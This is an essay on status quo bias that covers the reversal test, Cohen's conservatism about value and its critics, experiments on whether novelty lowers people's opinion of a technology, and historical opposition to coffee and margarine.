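Showing that an attempt is more likely to harm than to help would not be enough to justify a preference for the status quo, because the sizes of the possible harm and benefit matter as well as their probabilities. A change with a 60% chance of losing 1 and a 40% chance of gaining 10 has an expected gain of 3.4, even though it will probably do harm. A change with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 200 will almost certainly help, but it has an expected loss of about 1. Bostrom and Ord's comparison of expected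 losses and gains handles both cases. It works for attempts as well as successes, so a fair test can be applied to the attempt and include both how likely failure is and how bad it would be.

Bostrom and Ord could reply that they have already assumed a medically safe technology, which rules out a treatment that damages the brain. Under that assumption, a programme could still backfire, but only through what people do with the technology. For example, the treatment might work on every patient, but only rich families might get it and use their advantage to keep it that way.

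The possibility of backfiring also makes the double reversal test less decisive. Someone who distrusts interventions in general can refuse the therapy while the water is clean, and years later refuse to pour in fresh poison, because either attempt could go wrong. They can do this without changing their mind about whether an average of 100 or 110 is better. But they also have to decide whether to accept the therapy when the poison first arrives, when it carries the same risks and raises intelligence by the same 10 points. If they would accept it then but not while the water is clean, they must think that getting from 90 back to 100 is worth more than getting from 100 to 110. That may be true, and patients do accept more dangerous treatments when they are ill, but the risk of backfiring can't be the argument for it, because that risk is the same in both cases.

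Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. The possibility of backfiring suggests one such limit, because if the test compares attempts, an enthusiast who expects enhancement to go well and a critic who expects it to backfire can both answer it without giving the other a reason to change position.

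The test cannot settle that dispute, but it has led the critic to a claim that is easier to check. The critic began by claiming that a more intelligent society would be worse, but nobody has seen such a society. Now the critic claims that attempts to raise intelligence tend to go wrong, and researchers can gather some of the evidence on that by finding out how often a treatment fails, how soon doctors notice, and whether patients can stop taking it. A critic who really was worried about backfiring should become less worried after several good trials. If nothing would make them less worried, it is fair to suspect status quo bias again. It is also fair to suspect bias in an enthusiast who stays just as confident after several bad trials.

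There is a little evidence about whole societies. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that average IQ scores have risen steadily over the past few generations. If a more intelligent population were bound to be bored and oppressive, some sign of it might have appeared by now. This evidence is weak, because the rise was gradual and IQ scores are not the same thing as intelligence. It also doesn't show how large, sudden increases would affect a society, and no trial could reveal that in advance. On that question people have only rival intuitions about risk, and the reversal test cannot settle which is right. Still, it is more useful to know that the disagreement is about large, sudden increases than to argue about enhancement in general.

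### Cohen's principle

Even with a guarantee that all would go well, the *Australopithecus* tribe might still have objected because a way of life they cared about would end, however much their successors enjoyed poetry. Evidence about risk would not answer this objection.

The best-known defence of a preference for the status quo comes from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes this attitude as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. The view, now known as *conservatism about value*, is separate from political positions on issues such as taxes or immigration, so a person on the political left can hold it.

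Cohen rejects the idea that things matter only because of the value they contain, so that it is always good to exchange a thing for a slightly better one. Pugh and colleagues illustrate his view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from an extremely rare material and later realised that he could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing the material. Even if everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, Cohen would say Michelangelo should leave *David* alone, because someone who treats it as a mere container for beauty fails to appreciate it.

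Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something. A person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as with *David*, which anyone has a reason to preserve. A person can also value it because of its relation to them, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress. The dress may be ordinary, but a finer one would be no substitute. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

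Cohen accepts, however, that people should exchange what they have for a good enough replacement, although they should regret what they have lost. He also holds that justice always takes priority over conservation.

### Nebel's partial rescue

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to defend people who fail the reversal test. He argues that "status quo bias", by which he means any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, can be fully rational. He is defending a preference that a person would not have if the thing were not the status quo. Bostrom and Ord would call that preference status quo bias only if it were irrational.

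Nebel doesn't think that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something. He imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie will reverse every road sign and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven on the right. With the transition costs gone, Nebel expects many people to say that Parliament has no reason to prefer driving on the left, which is the status quo but has no special value.

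In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as he had before. Job may well be pleased to have more animals, but new children do not make up for dead ones, and Nebel thinks Job has reason to regret the exchange. That reason depends on the status quo, since it exists only because the first children existed, but it is a reason to care about those children rather than about the status quo as such.

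Most things are harder to classify than children or traffic rules. Nebel's opening example is the Coca-Cola Company, which in 1985 replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were outraged, and the company brought the old drink back. Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle justifies their reaction, because the recipe was not valuable for its own sake, but he allows that some people may have seen it as part of their culture. Anyone who uses the principle to oppose a technology will likewise have to ask whether it covers what the technology would replace.

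Nebel then applies the principle to intelligence. Raising or lowering the average would damage valuable things that exist now, such as our ways of life or our culture's picture of itself, so people have a reason to oppose both changes. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence could outweigh that reason.

Cohen's principle can protect a status quo that is already fairly good, but not one that is far from the best. Suppose that, on the earlier curve, each unit of change in either direction destroys existing things worth 3. Moving from 5 to 6 would gain 1 and lose 3, so people should stay at 5. But moving from 3 to 4 would gain 5 and lose 3, so people at 3 should move. With these numbers, any amount between 4.5 and 7.5 is worth keeping once people have it.

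This answers the argument that it would be a coincidence if the present value were at a peak. If people have reason to keep whatever valuable things exist, then the present value has an advantage because it is the present value, and no coincidence is needed. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point about human nature. A follower of Cohen does not have to claim that evolution produced an especially good human nature, because if humans had been different, people would have had the same reason to preserve that nature. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show how good the present value is, since it would apply equally if that value were 4.6 or 7 instead of 5.

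Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to him, because Bostrom and Ord had limited it to claims about consequences. Nebel disagrees. He argues that doing what one has reason to do can itself make the outcome better. In his example, a child can save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from the child's own mother, who would then drown. Two deaths are worse than one, but Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better overall if the child does not kill the mother, because in that world the child acts rightly. If he is right, preserving valuable things can also make an outcome better, and Cohen's principle is relevant to Bostrom and Ord's question. Many consequentialists, who think an act is right only because of its results, would reject this step, and they would probably reject Cohen's principle too.

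Nebel does not offer a new argument for the principle, so his conclusion holds only for people who already accept it. He also warns that status quo bias could lead them to give the principle too much weight or to use it as a rationalisation. The principle gives no reason to keep injustice or suffering, which are not valuable. Ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery, and Nebel believes that in most such cases, ending the harm matters more than preserving what is good.

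### Is the principle a bias itself?

In a footnote to *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call Cohen's attitude "suspiciously similar to status quo bias". They think the worry is more serious for things like *David* than for things like the wedding dress. Nebel says he shares the suspicion, but he doesn't use "status quo bias" as a criticism. They all agree that Cohen's principle favours things because they exist, but they disagree about whether that is a mistake.

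The experiments on mugs and electricity cannot show whether the preference is reasonable, because people would favour existing things whether they were making an error or responding to a good reason. But the experiments do weaken the case for the principle, which rests largely on how people feel about examples such as *David*. If people tend to favour whatever already exists, they would probably feel this way even if the principle were false.

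Pugh and colleagues describe a case that helps separate the two explanations. This time Michelangelo has enough of the rare material to carve *Eve* without harming *David*. As soon as he finishes, he announces that he could make an even better statue, but only by destroying *Eve*. Most people will mind this much less than the destruction of *David*. Both statues exist and are beautiful, so existence alone cannot explain the difference. Pugh and colleagues think that *David* matters more because it has a long history that people share.

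If they are right, a concern for history is easier to defend than the refusal of Knetsch's students to trade mugs they had owned for a few minutes, because those mugs are more like the new *Eve* than like *David*. The test is not conclusive, though. Nebel notes that people tend to regard things as better the longer they have existed. A bias in favour of old things would also lead people to protect *David* and not *Eve*.

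The history of human lifespans suggests that the reason to preserve things is often weak. Pugh and colleagues observe that a consistent follower of Cohen ought to find something slightly regrettable in the move from short lives to long ones, since a valuable way of life disappeared. Even if this was a loss, it does not seem to have counted at all against the measures that lengthened lives, and they infer that such a loss cannot count against lengthening lives further.

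The poisoned water supply leads to a similar result. By the time the poison is about to disappear, people have lived for years with an average intelligence of 100, and their customs and institutions exist at that level. According to Bader's review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen's principle sometimes requires people to actively preserve a thing, not merely refrain from destroying it. Cohen's followers should therefore see at least some reason to keep the average at 100 by adding poison. If they see none, or only a tiny one, the reason not to take the therapy today should be tiny as well.

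Bader also finds logical problems in the principle if it means that existing things have extra value. Suppose the extra value is 3. A painting worth 10 then counts as 13, and its owner should not exchange it for one worth 12. But if the owner makes the exchange anyway, the new painting becomes the existing one and counts as 15, so the owner should be glad of an exchange they should not have made.

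The order of events can matter too. If a third painting worth 14 is also available, the owner of the first should take the third, because 14 is more than 13, and should not take the second. But an owner who wrongly takes the second should then keep it rather than swap it for the third, because the second now counts as 15.

Bad things are a bigger problem for Cohen's principle. If existing good things count for more than their ordinary value, existing bad things would naturally count as worse than theirs. A situation worth −10 would count as −13, so people should exchange it for one worth −12. Once in place, that one would count as −15, so they should exchange it for one worth −14, and so on. Each exchange would look like an improvement, but the situation would keep getting worse. Cohen could limit the principle to good things, but Bader asks what would justify treating bad things differently.

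Nebel partly answers this by arguing that an owner can prefer whichever painting they currently own without contradiction, because each preference is relative to a different starting point. This seems right for Job, who can love his new children without having wanted the exchange. It is less comforting to an owner stuck with a painting they should never have chosen. Bader thinks the trouble comes from treating the principle as a bonus, and that it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status we ought to respect. That would avoid the strange arithmetic but make the principle harder to weigh against the benefits of a new technology.

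### What is worth preserving?

Pugh and colleagues argue that even if the principle is sound, it gives no general objection to human enhancement, partly because other values can outweigh it. Cohen was an egalitarian who wanted to reduce the influence of luck on people's lives, and being born with less talent than others is a matter of luck. He also thought that justice always takes priority over conservation, so he seems to have had a strong reason to support some kinds of genetic enhancement.

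Another reason is that many enhancements would conserve something. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man named Edward who takes a drug that adds thirty years to his life and stops his mind and body from declining. The drug is an enhancement, but it preserves Edward and his abilities. They also imagine a husband who takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage. Cohen had written that he would not want to remove envy from humanity, because our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. The drug reduces one of the husband's faults, but it preserves his marriage.

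People can also improve a thing without replacing it. Cohen's example is All Souls College in Oxford, which he wanted to remain what it is, though not exactly as it is. The college has acquired plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would not be an acceptable change, even if it were handsome. Pugh and colleagues call acceptable changes *organic*, and say that a change can be organic even if it is made quickly, such as installing electricity in a week. Building the tower slowly would not make it organic. They admit the idea is hard to define.

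Applied to people, it suggests that a modest improvement in memory would be no more objectionable than an education, but turning someone into a very different kind of being might be. A person can usually survive becoming cleverer, whereas *David* could not survive becoming *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues report the philosopher Robert Adams's argument that people have reason to prefer their own lives, if these are good, to better lives that would be "too thoroughly different" in their projects and friendships. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* also discusses a distinction between what makes someone the same individual over time and what makes their continued existence meaningful to them. A large enhancement might preserve the individual but destroy most of what they cared about.

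*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) offers a simpler account of why existing things deserve some protection. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, sometimes even things of little value, and losing them hurts. That is a reason to prefer an object somebody is attached to over an equally good one that nobody is.

This account rests on facts that few people would deny, which is an advantage, but it also makes Cohen's principle vulnerable to the reversal test again. If the loss is the pain of breaking an attachment, it is an ordinary bad consequence and looks very much like a transition cost. The people who loved the old way of life suffer that pain once, and their grandchildren, who never knew that life, do not suffer it. Anyone who wants to protect an existing practice for much longer than a lifetime will therefore need a reason that does not depend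 on people's present attachment to it.

### What survival over time can show

Another reason to keep old arrangements is that they have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many writers understand conservatism as distrusting abstract reasoning in politics and appealing to living tradition, while allowing limited reform. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, bases caution about change on scepticism about how much we know. On this view, an arrangement may be better than anyone can explain, because it has survived difficulties that nobody remembers.

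An institution's long survival is evidence that its risk of collapse has been low. An institution with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is 1%, that chance rises to 37%, and if it is 0.1%, to about 90%. When an institution has lasted a century, we can therefore be fairly sure that its yearly risk was below 5%, though we can't easily tell 1% from 0.1%. An untried replacement might have any of these risks. This is a respectable answer to the reversal test, because it explains why someone might distrust a change in either direction without thinking that the present arrangement is the best possible.

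Societies differ and have changed over time, so people have often lived with values slightly above and below the present one. The argument from survival is therefore stronger against a large change than against a small one, because somebody has probably already tried something similar to the small change.

Survival is also a poor guide to whether an arrangement is good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because the people who benefited from it had the power to maintain it. Bostrom and Ord's point about evolution applies to institutions too, since the traits that help an institution last may not be the ones that make people's lives go well.

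The arithmetic also holds only if the yearly risk stays the same. A change in the environment can make a long record nearly worthless, as it did for the human taste for sugar. Suppose a village has always let everyone fish its lake freely, and this worked for centuries with rowing boats and hand nets. Once engines and sonar arrive, the same custom could empty the lake in ten years. The villagers can no longer keep both the custom and the fish, so they can't decide what to do just by preferring the status quo.

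In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher draws a similar conclusion from Cohen's principle. He suggests that people may need biomedical enhancement to maintain the values they now live by. If so, a conservative would have a reason to support enhancement, much as a villager who loves the lake has a reason to limit the fishing.

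## Do people judge technologies more harshly because they are new?

Long use is some evidence that a technology is safe, so people who trust old technologies more than new ones may be reasoning well. To test whether newness itself lowers people's opinion of a technology, an experimenter has to change how new it seems and nothing else. Smiley and Fisher (2022) tried this in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* with aerogel, a very light, porous material that few people have heard of.

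### One material, two dates

Researchers asked about 400 people online for their age, then told half of them that aerogel was invented 15 years before they were born and the other half that it was invented 15 years after. Someone born in 1980 read either 1965 or 1995. Everyone was told that aerogel was now widely used. Participants then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

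People who saw the earlier date gave higher ratings, so newness had a small effect in this experiment. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the earlier date would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, with ties split evenly.

Newness may matter even less than that. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and 396 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population. This was a student project, judging by the course number in the title of the pilot report, *Psych 251* (2025). The average rating was 1.15 with the earlier date and 1.04 with the later one, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Excluding people who already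 knew of aerogel or misremembered the date barely changed the result.

The replication doesn't refute the original. Its margin of error runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes both zero and the original 0.25. A sample of this size had only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. About 70 of the participants had also already heard of aerogel, and Wu suggests they may not have believed the date. Averaging the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.17 points. That is probably a better guess than either result alone, although it may still be too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

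Both of Wu's groups gave aerogel a clearly positive average rating. People who thought it was fairly new still thought it had done society good.

### What the dates can and cannot separate

Even if the effect is real, it could be sensible, because changing aerogel's invention date also changed the evidence about its safety. A 25-year-old who took part in 2025 read one of two invention dates, 1985 or 2015. Forty years of wide use without a known disaster is better evidence of safety than ten, so a 25-year-old given the earlier date has some reason to rate aerogel higher.

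Smiley and Fisher considered whether people prefer older technology regardless of their own birth year. The made-up dates depended on each person's age, so older participants read earlier dates. In Wu's version, a 60-year-old told that aerogel came after their birth read 1980, while a 25-year-old told that it came before theirs read 1985. If people were judging by the calendar date, older participants should have given higher ratings overall. Wu found no such relationship, but older people may be warier of technology, which could hide a preference for early dates.

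If people were sensibly responding to how long a technology had been in use, the effect of its invention date should shrink with age. The two dates were always 30 years apart, but the 25-year-old compares 10 years of use with 40, while the 60-year-old compares 45 with 75. If people cared only whether the invention came before or after their birth, the effect should be the same at every age. A model that Wu fitted to the original data puts the effect at about half a point for a 25-year-old and zero for a 60-year-old, as the first explanation predicts. In Wu's own data, the effect tended to grow with age instead. Neither pattern was strong enough to rule out chance, so the question remains open.

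The experiment also tests something slightly different from the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord describe. Both versions said aerogel was "now widely used", so it was always part of the present state of affairs. Smiley and Fisher use "status quo" for the world as people first knew it. Someone attached to that world may want to change the present one, for example by getting rid of smartphones. Such a person would pass the reversal test, because they want less of something. The test will therefore often fail to detect a bias towards the technology of one's childhood.

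### Sixty technologies and a person's age

The other three studies bring the total to 2,454 adults and use real technologies with their real dates. People's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their opinion of it. Klement's *Good old times, innovation edition* describes one of these studies, in which 804 Americans rated inventions such as the microwave oven, the disposable camera and the Xbox 360 on the same scale from −3 to +3. They saw the year of each invention and a link to its Wikipedia entry. The older people were when something was invented, the worse they rated it.

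In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?*, Fisher says that the follow-up studies covered more than sixty technologies and found a gradual trend. The later an invention appeared, whether before or after a person's birth, the less favorably that person tends to view it.

A straight-line trend of this kind is hard to interpret. A person's age when something was invented is the year of invention minus the year of birth, so a trend in that age can't be told apart from two separate trends, one in each year. Here are some invented ratings that fall by 0.02 points for every year of age at invention:

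| | Microwave oven (1955) | Xbox 360 (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Person born in 1950 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Person born in 1990 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Both people rate the Xbox one point below the microwave, and the older person rates each 0.8 points lower than the younger person does. We would get exactly these numbers if everyone thought the Xbox had done less good than the microwave and if older people were gloomier about all technology. Neither opinion depends on whether the technology was new to the person.

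A bend in the trend would be more informative than a steady slope. If people rated everything invented before their birth the same and gave lower ratings only to later inventions, the two people in the table would nearly agree about the microwave and disagree about the Xbox, which general gloom could not explain. Smiley and Fisher say that people are more positive about technologies from before their earliest memories, but a steady slope would also produce this result.

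The relationship varied with how much people relied on the status quo when making decisions. This finding points more directly to the status quo, because it would be harder to explain if the whole trend came from older people being gloomy and newer gadgets being worse.

### What people had as children

People of the same age often grew up with different things, so researchers can try to separate the effects of childhood experience from those of age. In December 2019, psychologists gave 1,500 American adults a list of technologies and social changes that included television, social media, heavy metal music and single-parent homes. The participants marked which they had experienced growing up and which they thought were contributing to a decline in today's youth.

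On average, people were 56% more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it, a gap of nine percentage points. The gap fell to four points when the analysis allowed for some items being more widely blamed than others, so more than half of the original gap seems to reflect what the items were. It also came to four points when the analysis allowed for age. That is small, but it is better evidence than the trend in the table, because neither general pessimism nor a low opinion of a particular technology can easily explain it.

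The survey has other weaknesses. Families chose whether to adopt a technology, and those who did may have viewed it more favorably from the start. The wording told participants that children appeared to be in decline and asked for the causes, so the survey measured what people blame for a decline more than whether they believe in one.

The order of the questions was random, which makes that part a real experiment. The link between experience and blame was five points when people first listed what they had grown up with, and three when they first listed the causes of decline. The researchers think remembering a harmless childhood with a technology makes people less inclined to blame it. But people who have just said they had television may also be reluctant to call it corrupting, since that would reflect badly on them.

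Even if people who grew up with a technology reliably judged it differently from people who didn't, we still wouldn't know which group was biased. Older people can compare life before and after the smartphone, while teenagers have to imagine life without it. Fisher raises the possibility that older people are in a better position to criticise it, though he thinks the pattern across many technologies is evidence against this. He also says he never questioned television as a child and would now gladly swap the hours he spent watching it for being able to play the piano. Growing up with television seems to have made him too lenient towards it.

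### When age should not matter

Bias is easier to detect when people judge things whose quality doesn't depend much on a long record. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, reports five studies in which people rated a policy, a medical practice, a painting, a tree and a consumer good more favourably the longer they were told it had existed. This is reasonable for the medical practice, since doctors have had longer to notice any harm. It is less clear why age should make a painting look better when people can see it for themselves, although they may value its history.

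The first of these studies asked people about two university degree requirements, one in force and the other proposed. The researchers varied how long the existing requirement had been in place and found that people favored it more when it had been there longer. They noted that loss aversion might have contributed, because participants' choices could lead to a change in the requirement. People may also have favored an older requirement because a rule that has lasted for decades has probably survived some complaints.

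In *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology*, Feifer mentions a similar result that Smiley and Fisher cite. People rated acupuncture more favourably when they read that it was 2,000 years old than when they read that it was 200. Two hundred years should be enough for patients to notice whether a treatment hurts them, so another 1,800 years add little evidence. Favouring the older treatment therefore looks more like a mistake than favouring a 40-year-old material over a 10-year-old one.

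A cleaner test for technology would compare people born just before an invention with people born just after it. For something invented in 1990, people born in 1988 and 1992 are nearly the same age and can judge it by the same track record. If the second group liked the technology noticeably more, neither its track record nor their age could explain the difference. But a bias that grows gradually with age would hardly show up over four years, so finding no difference would not rule it out.

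### Newness can also be attractive

People often like new things more than old ones. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* suggests that this happens because people avoid things that have disappointed them, so they rarely discover when a bad first impression was just bad luck. This explanation doesn't depend on a love of novelty.

For example, suppose that half of all visits to a café go well, and that customers never return after a bad one. Of 100 people who try it, 50 give up after the first visit and another 25 after the second. These 75 people will keep their poor opinion of the café because they no longer go there. People will tend to rate a new café next door higher, even if it is no better and none of them cares about novelty, because no one has had a bad visit there yet.

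Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The innovation bias*, found an attraction to the new in four preregistered experiments. The experiments tracked people's hand movements as they chose between two options. When the choice was between something current and something innovative, such as a car and a self-driving car, the path of the hand bent towards the innovative option. When it was between something historical and something current, such as a carriage and a car, the path bent towards the historical one. If people simply preferred the status quo, the path should have bent towards the current option both times.

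Someone whose hand drifts towards a self-driving car may not want the streets full of them. Smiley and Fisher asked about the effect on society, whereas the café example is about what people would like for themselves. Somebody may want a new phone and still think phones are bad for society. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that people generally dislike new things. At most, newness seems to make some kinds of judgement about technology less favourable.

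### Leaving the experience machine

Another set of experiments comes closer to Bostrom and Ord's idea because it reverses the status quo while asking about the same two states. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted for the rest of their lives. Once connected, they would believe everything was real. He expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that there must be more to a good life than how it feels to the person living it.

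The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another refused to plug into an experience machine. But they were choosing between a strange machine and the life they already had, so they may have preferred what was familiar.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, therefore reversed the scenario, starting with people who are already in the experience machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your brain has been plugged into the machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

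De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different versions of the scenario. Among students told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay in the machine. The share was 50% among those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% among those told they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. If people refuse the machine because they want to live in reality, about the same share should choose to leave it as refuse to enter. But only 54% left in the first version, compared with the 84% who refused to enter in the other study. De Brigard concludes that people tend to prefer the life they have, and that their refusal to plug in is not good evidence that they value reality.

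The comparison is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 24 students. The true share who would stay could easily be anywhere from 28% to 65%. The share who refuse to enter also depends heavily on the wording. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) gave 140 Americans a version of the scenario meant to remove distractions and asked them what would be best for themselves. Only 58% said they should stay out, close to the 54% of De Brigard's students who chose to leave. If that is the right comparison, there is hardly any status quo effect. The participants and questions differed too much for either comparison to settle whether the effect exists.

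Weijers had earlier tried to measure the separate influences in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story lowered the share who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves lowered it by another 12 points. The last version also removed the status quo by making the stranger someone who had already spent half their life in the machine. This lowered the share by 12 more points. Together, the changes lowered it from 84% to about 44%.

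The status quo therefore accounts for 12 of the 40 points, or perhaps up to 24 if people choosing for a stranger are also less attached to the stranger's present life. Some of the rest seems to come from people not accepting the conditions of the thought experiment. By Weijers's count, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored one of these conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

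People may also refuse to leave their present life because of the people in it. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would have lost specific things by unplugging, such as their relationships. Weijers tested how much this matters by telling another 101 people that all their friends and family had already decided to enter machines of their own. The share who thought they should plug in rose from 42% to 68%.

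This weakens the case for calling the students biased. A student who stays in the machine to keep a best friend, even a simulated one, has a reason beyond preferring the status quo. Many would see this as the attachment that Cohen defended, though it is odd to be loyal to a friend who never existed. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also mentions risk aversion, which is a sensible reason to stay when nobody has said what the real life is like. The students who heard about Monaco knew more about what awaited them, yet half of them still stayed, so fear of the unknown is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Attachment could still be part of it, because these students too would have left everyone behind.

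### From an average to a particular worry

These results may not apply directly to human enhancement, because a drug that changes how people think differs from aerogel in more than how new it is, and people may object to those other differences. It is still reasonable to suspect that people dislike enhancement partly because it is new. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* calls this plausible, citing the general status quo experiments and past opposition to other technologies.

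A fair test of whether people judge AI more harshly because it is new would describe the same system to everyone, with the same abilities and safety record, and change only whether it was new or long established. If people liked the established system better, newness would be affecting their judgement. The description would need to include the safety record, because people told only that a system had been in use for thirty years could reasonably infer that it was safer.

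Even a well-established effect of newness would justify only a modest correction. If newness lowers ratings by a quarter of a point, someone who rates a technology at −2 should perhaps move to −1.75. They would still think it does a great deal of harm, and they could not learn from the correction whether their reasons were good.

In the survey about childhood, 74% of adults thought that social media was corrupting the young, as did 66% of those who had grown up with it. Lack of experience may explain some of the difference between these figures, but it can't explain why two thirds of the people who grew up with social media were worried too. None of these ratings measures what social media does to children, so they can't show whether the worry is justified.

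## Why did people resist coffee, margarine and farm machines?

Nobody who rated aerogel stood to lose a job over it, but many people who fought new technologies in the past had something to lose. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, thinks this is mainly why they fought. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), he studied some 600 years of opposition to innovations and concluded that arguments about morals, health and safety, which may be legitimate, often hide economic worries. He told The Conversation that people "resist loss" and don't oppose things simply because they are new.

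If he is right, we can explain much of this resistance without any psychological bias. On his theory, opposition should grow when people start to lose money or power because of a technology, which may be decades after it first appears, whereas opposition to newness itself should be strongest at the start.

### Coffee and the people who drank it together

Sufi mystics in Yemen drank coffee in the fifteenth century to stay awake during night devotions, and the habit spread to Mecca. One night in June 1511, Kha'ir Beg, who policed the city's markets and morals for the Mamluk sultan in Cairo, came across a group of men drinking it near the Great Mosque. He called together the city's religious scholars, who condemned such gatherings but were less sure about the drink, because Islamic law generally permits a plant unless it does harm. Two physicians then testified that coffee was harmful. Kha'ir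 Beg banned it, burned the stocks he found and had some sellers flogged.

The ban did not last. The sultan replied with a decree against the gatherings, but it did not clearly forbid coffee, and people began drinking it again. Kha'ir Beg lost his post about a year later. Popular versions add that coffee drinkers had mocked him in verse and that the sultan had him executed over the ban, but both details are much less reliable than the record of the meeting.

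Later officials distinguished more clearly between coffee and the gatherings where people drank it. In the 1520s, a jurist in Mecca closed the coffeehouses while accepting that coffee was lawful. In Cairo in the 1530s, after a mob attacked coffeehouses, a judge served coffee to a group of people at his home and talked with them for hours, looking for signs of intoxication. He saw none and ruled in favour of coffee.

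The Ottoman sultan Murad IV closed Istanbul's coffeehouses in 1633, after a great fire. He had reason to fear places where soldiers met and talked, since rebellious troops had deposed and killed his brother Osman II eleven years earlier. Stories that Murad roamed the city in disguise and beheaded coffee drinkers are poorly documented. He banned tobacco around the same time, and most of the executions in the chronicles are of smokers. The coffeehouses eventually reopened, and the state kept taxing coffee.

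Charles II of England was more open about his motives. In a proclamation of December 1675, he ordered the coffeehouses to close by 10 January. He complained that they attracted "idle and disaffected persons" who spread false reports about his government, and that tradesmen wasted time there when they should have been working. People could still drink coffee at home. The sellers protested, and lawyers doubted that the Crown could cancel licences already granted. Charles backed down two days before the deadline and let the sellers stay open if they promised to keep out scandalous papers and talk.

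*The Women's Petition Against Coffee* (1674) is an anonymous, bawdy satire in which wives complain that coffee has made their husbands impotent. Writers on coffee often cite it as evidence of popular opposition, but there is no good reason to think that aggrieved wives wrote it.

The fear of the drink was mistaken, and the judge in Cairo found a sensible way to check it. The fear of political talk was realistic, because people did criticise the government in coffeehouses, and Charles, whose father had been beheaded, had a lot to lose. Juma's theory fits Charles's case well, but it fits some of the scholars in Mecca less well, because a jurist who sincerely wondered whether God permitted coffee was not protecting an income.

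### Margarine and the dairy farmers

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869, after Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap substitute for butter. He made it from beef fat and milk. American factories began making it in the 1870s, and dairy farmers asked their legislators for help against a cheaper rival to one of their main products.

Opponents of margarine said that it was a fraud and that manufacturers made it with diseased animals and filthy fat. The governor of Minnesota called it a product of "depraved human genius". The charge of fraud was partly true, because many dealers sold margarine as butter and buyers could not easily tell the difference. Honest labels would have dealt with that, but the dairy industry wanted much stronger measures.

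In 1886, Congress put a tax of two cents a pound on margarine and made manufacturers and dealers buy expensive annual licences. In 1902, it raised the tax on margarine coloured yellow to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent. Production fell by more than half in about two years. By then, over thirty states had banned yellow margarine. A few had required makers to dye margarine pink, until the Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's pink law in 1898.

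The dairy industry argued that dyeing margarine yellow deceived customers. But butter is naturally paler in winter, and dairies dyed it yellow too, which Congress expressly allowed. This makes it hard to believe that the main aim was to protect customers from artificial colour.

The dairy industry also tried to control what experts said. In 1943, during a wartime butter shortage, a young economist at Iowa State College wrote in a pamphlet that margarine compared well with butter in nutrition and taste. Dairy groups protested, and the college made him revise it. Theodore Schultz, the head of his department and later a Nobel laureate, left for Chicago over the affair.

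Congress repealed the federal taxes on margarine in 1950, partly because some farmers had come to support the product. By the 1930s, manufacturers were making most margarine from American cottonseed and soybean oil, so southern cotton growers and midwestern soybean growers wanted it to sell. Shoppers were also tired of kneading dye into white margarine at home. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967, by which time Americans had been eating more margarine than butter for about a decade.

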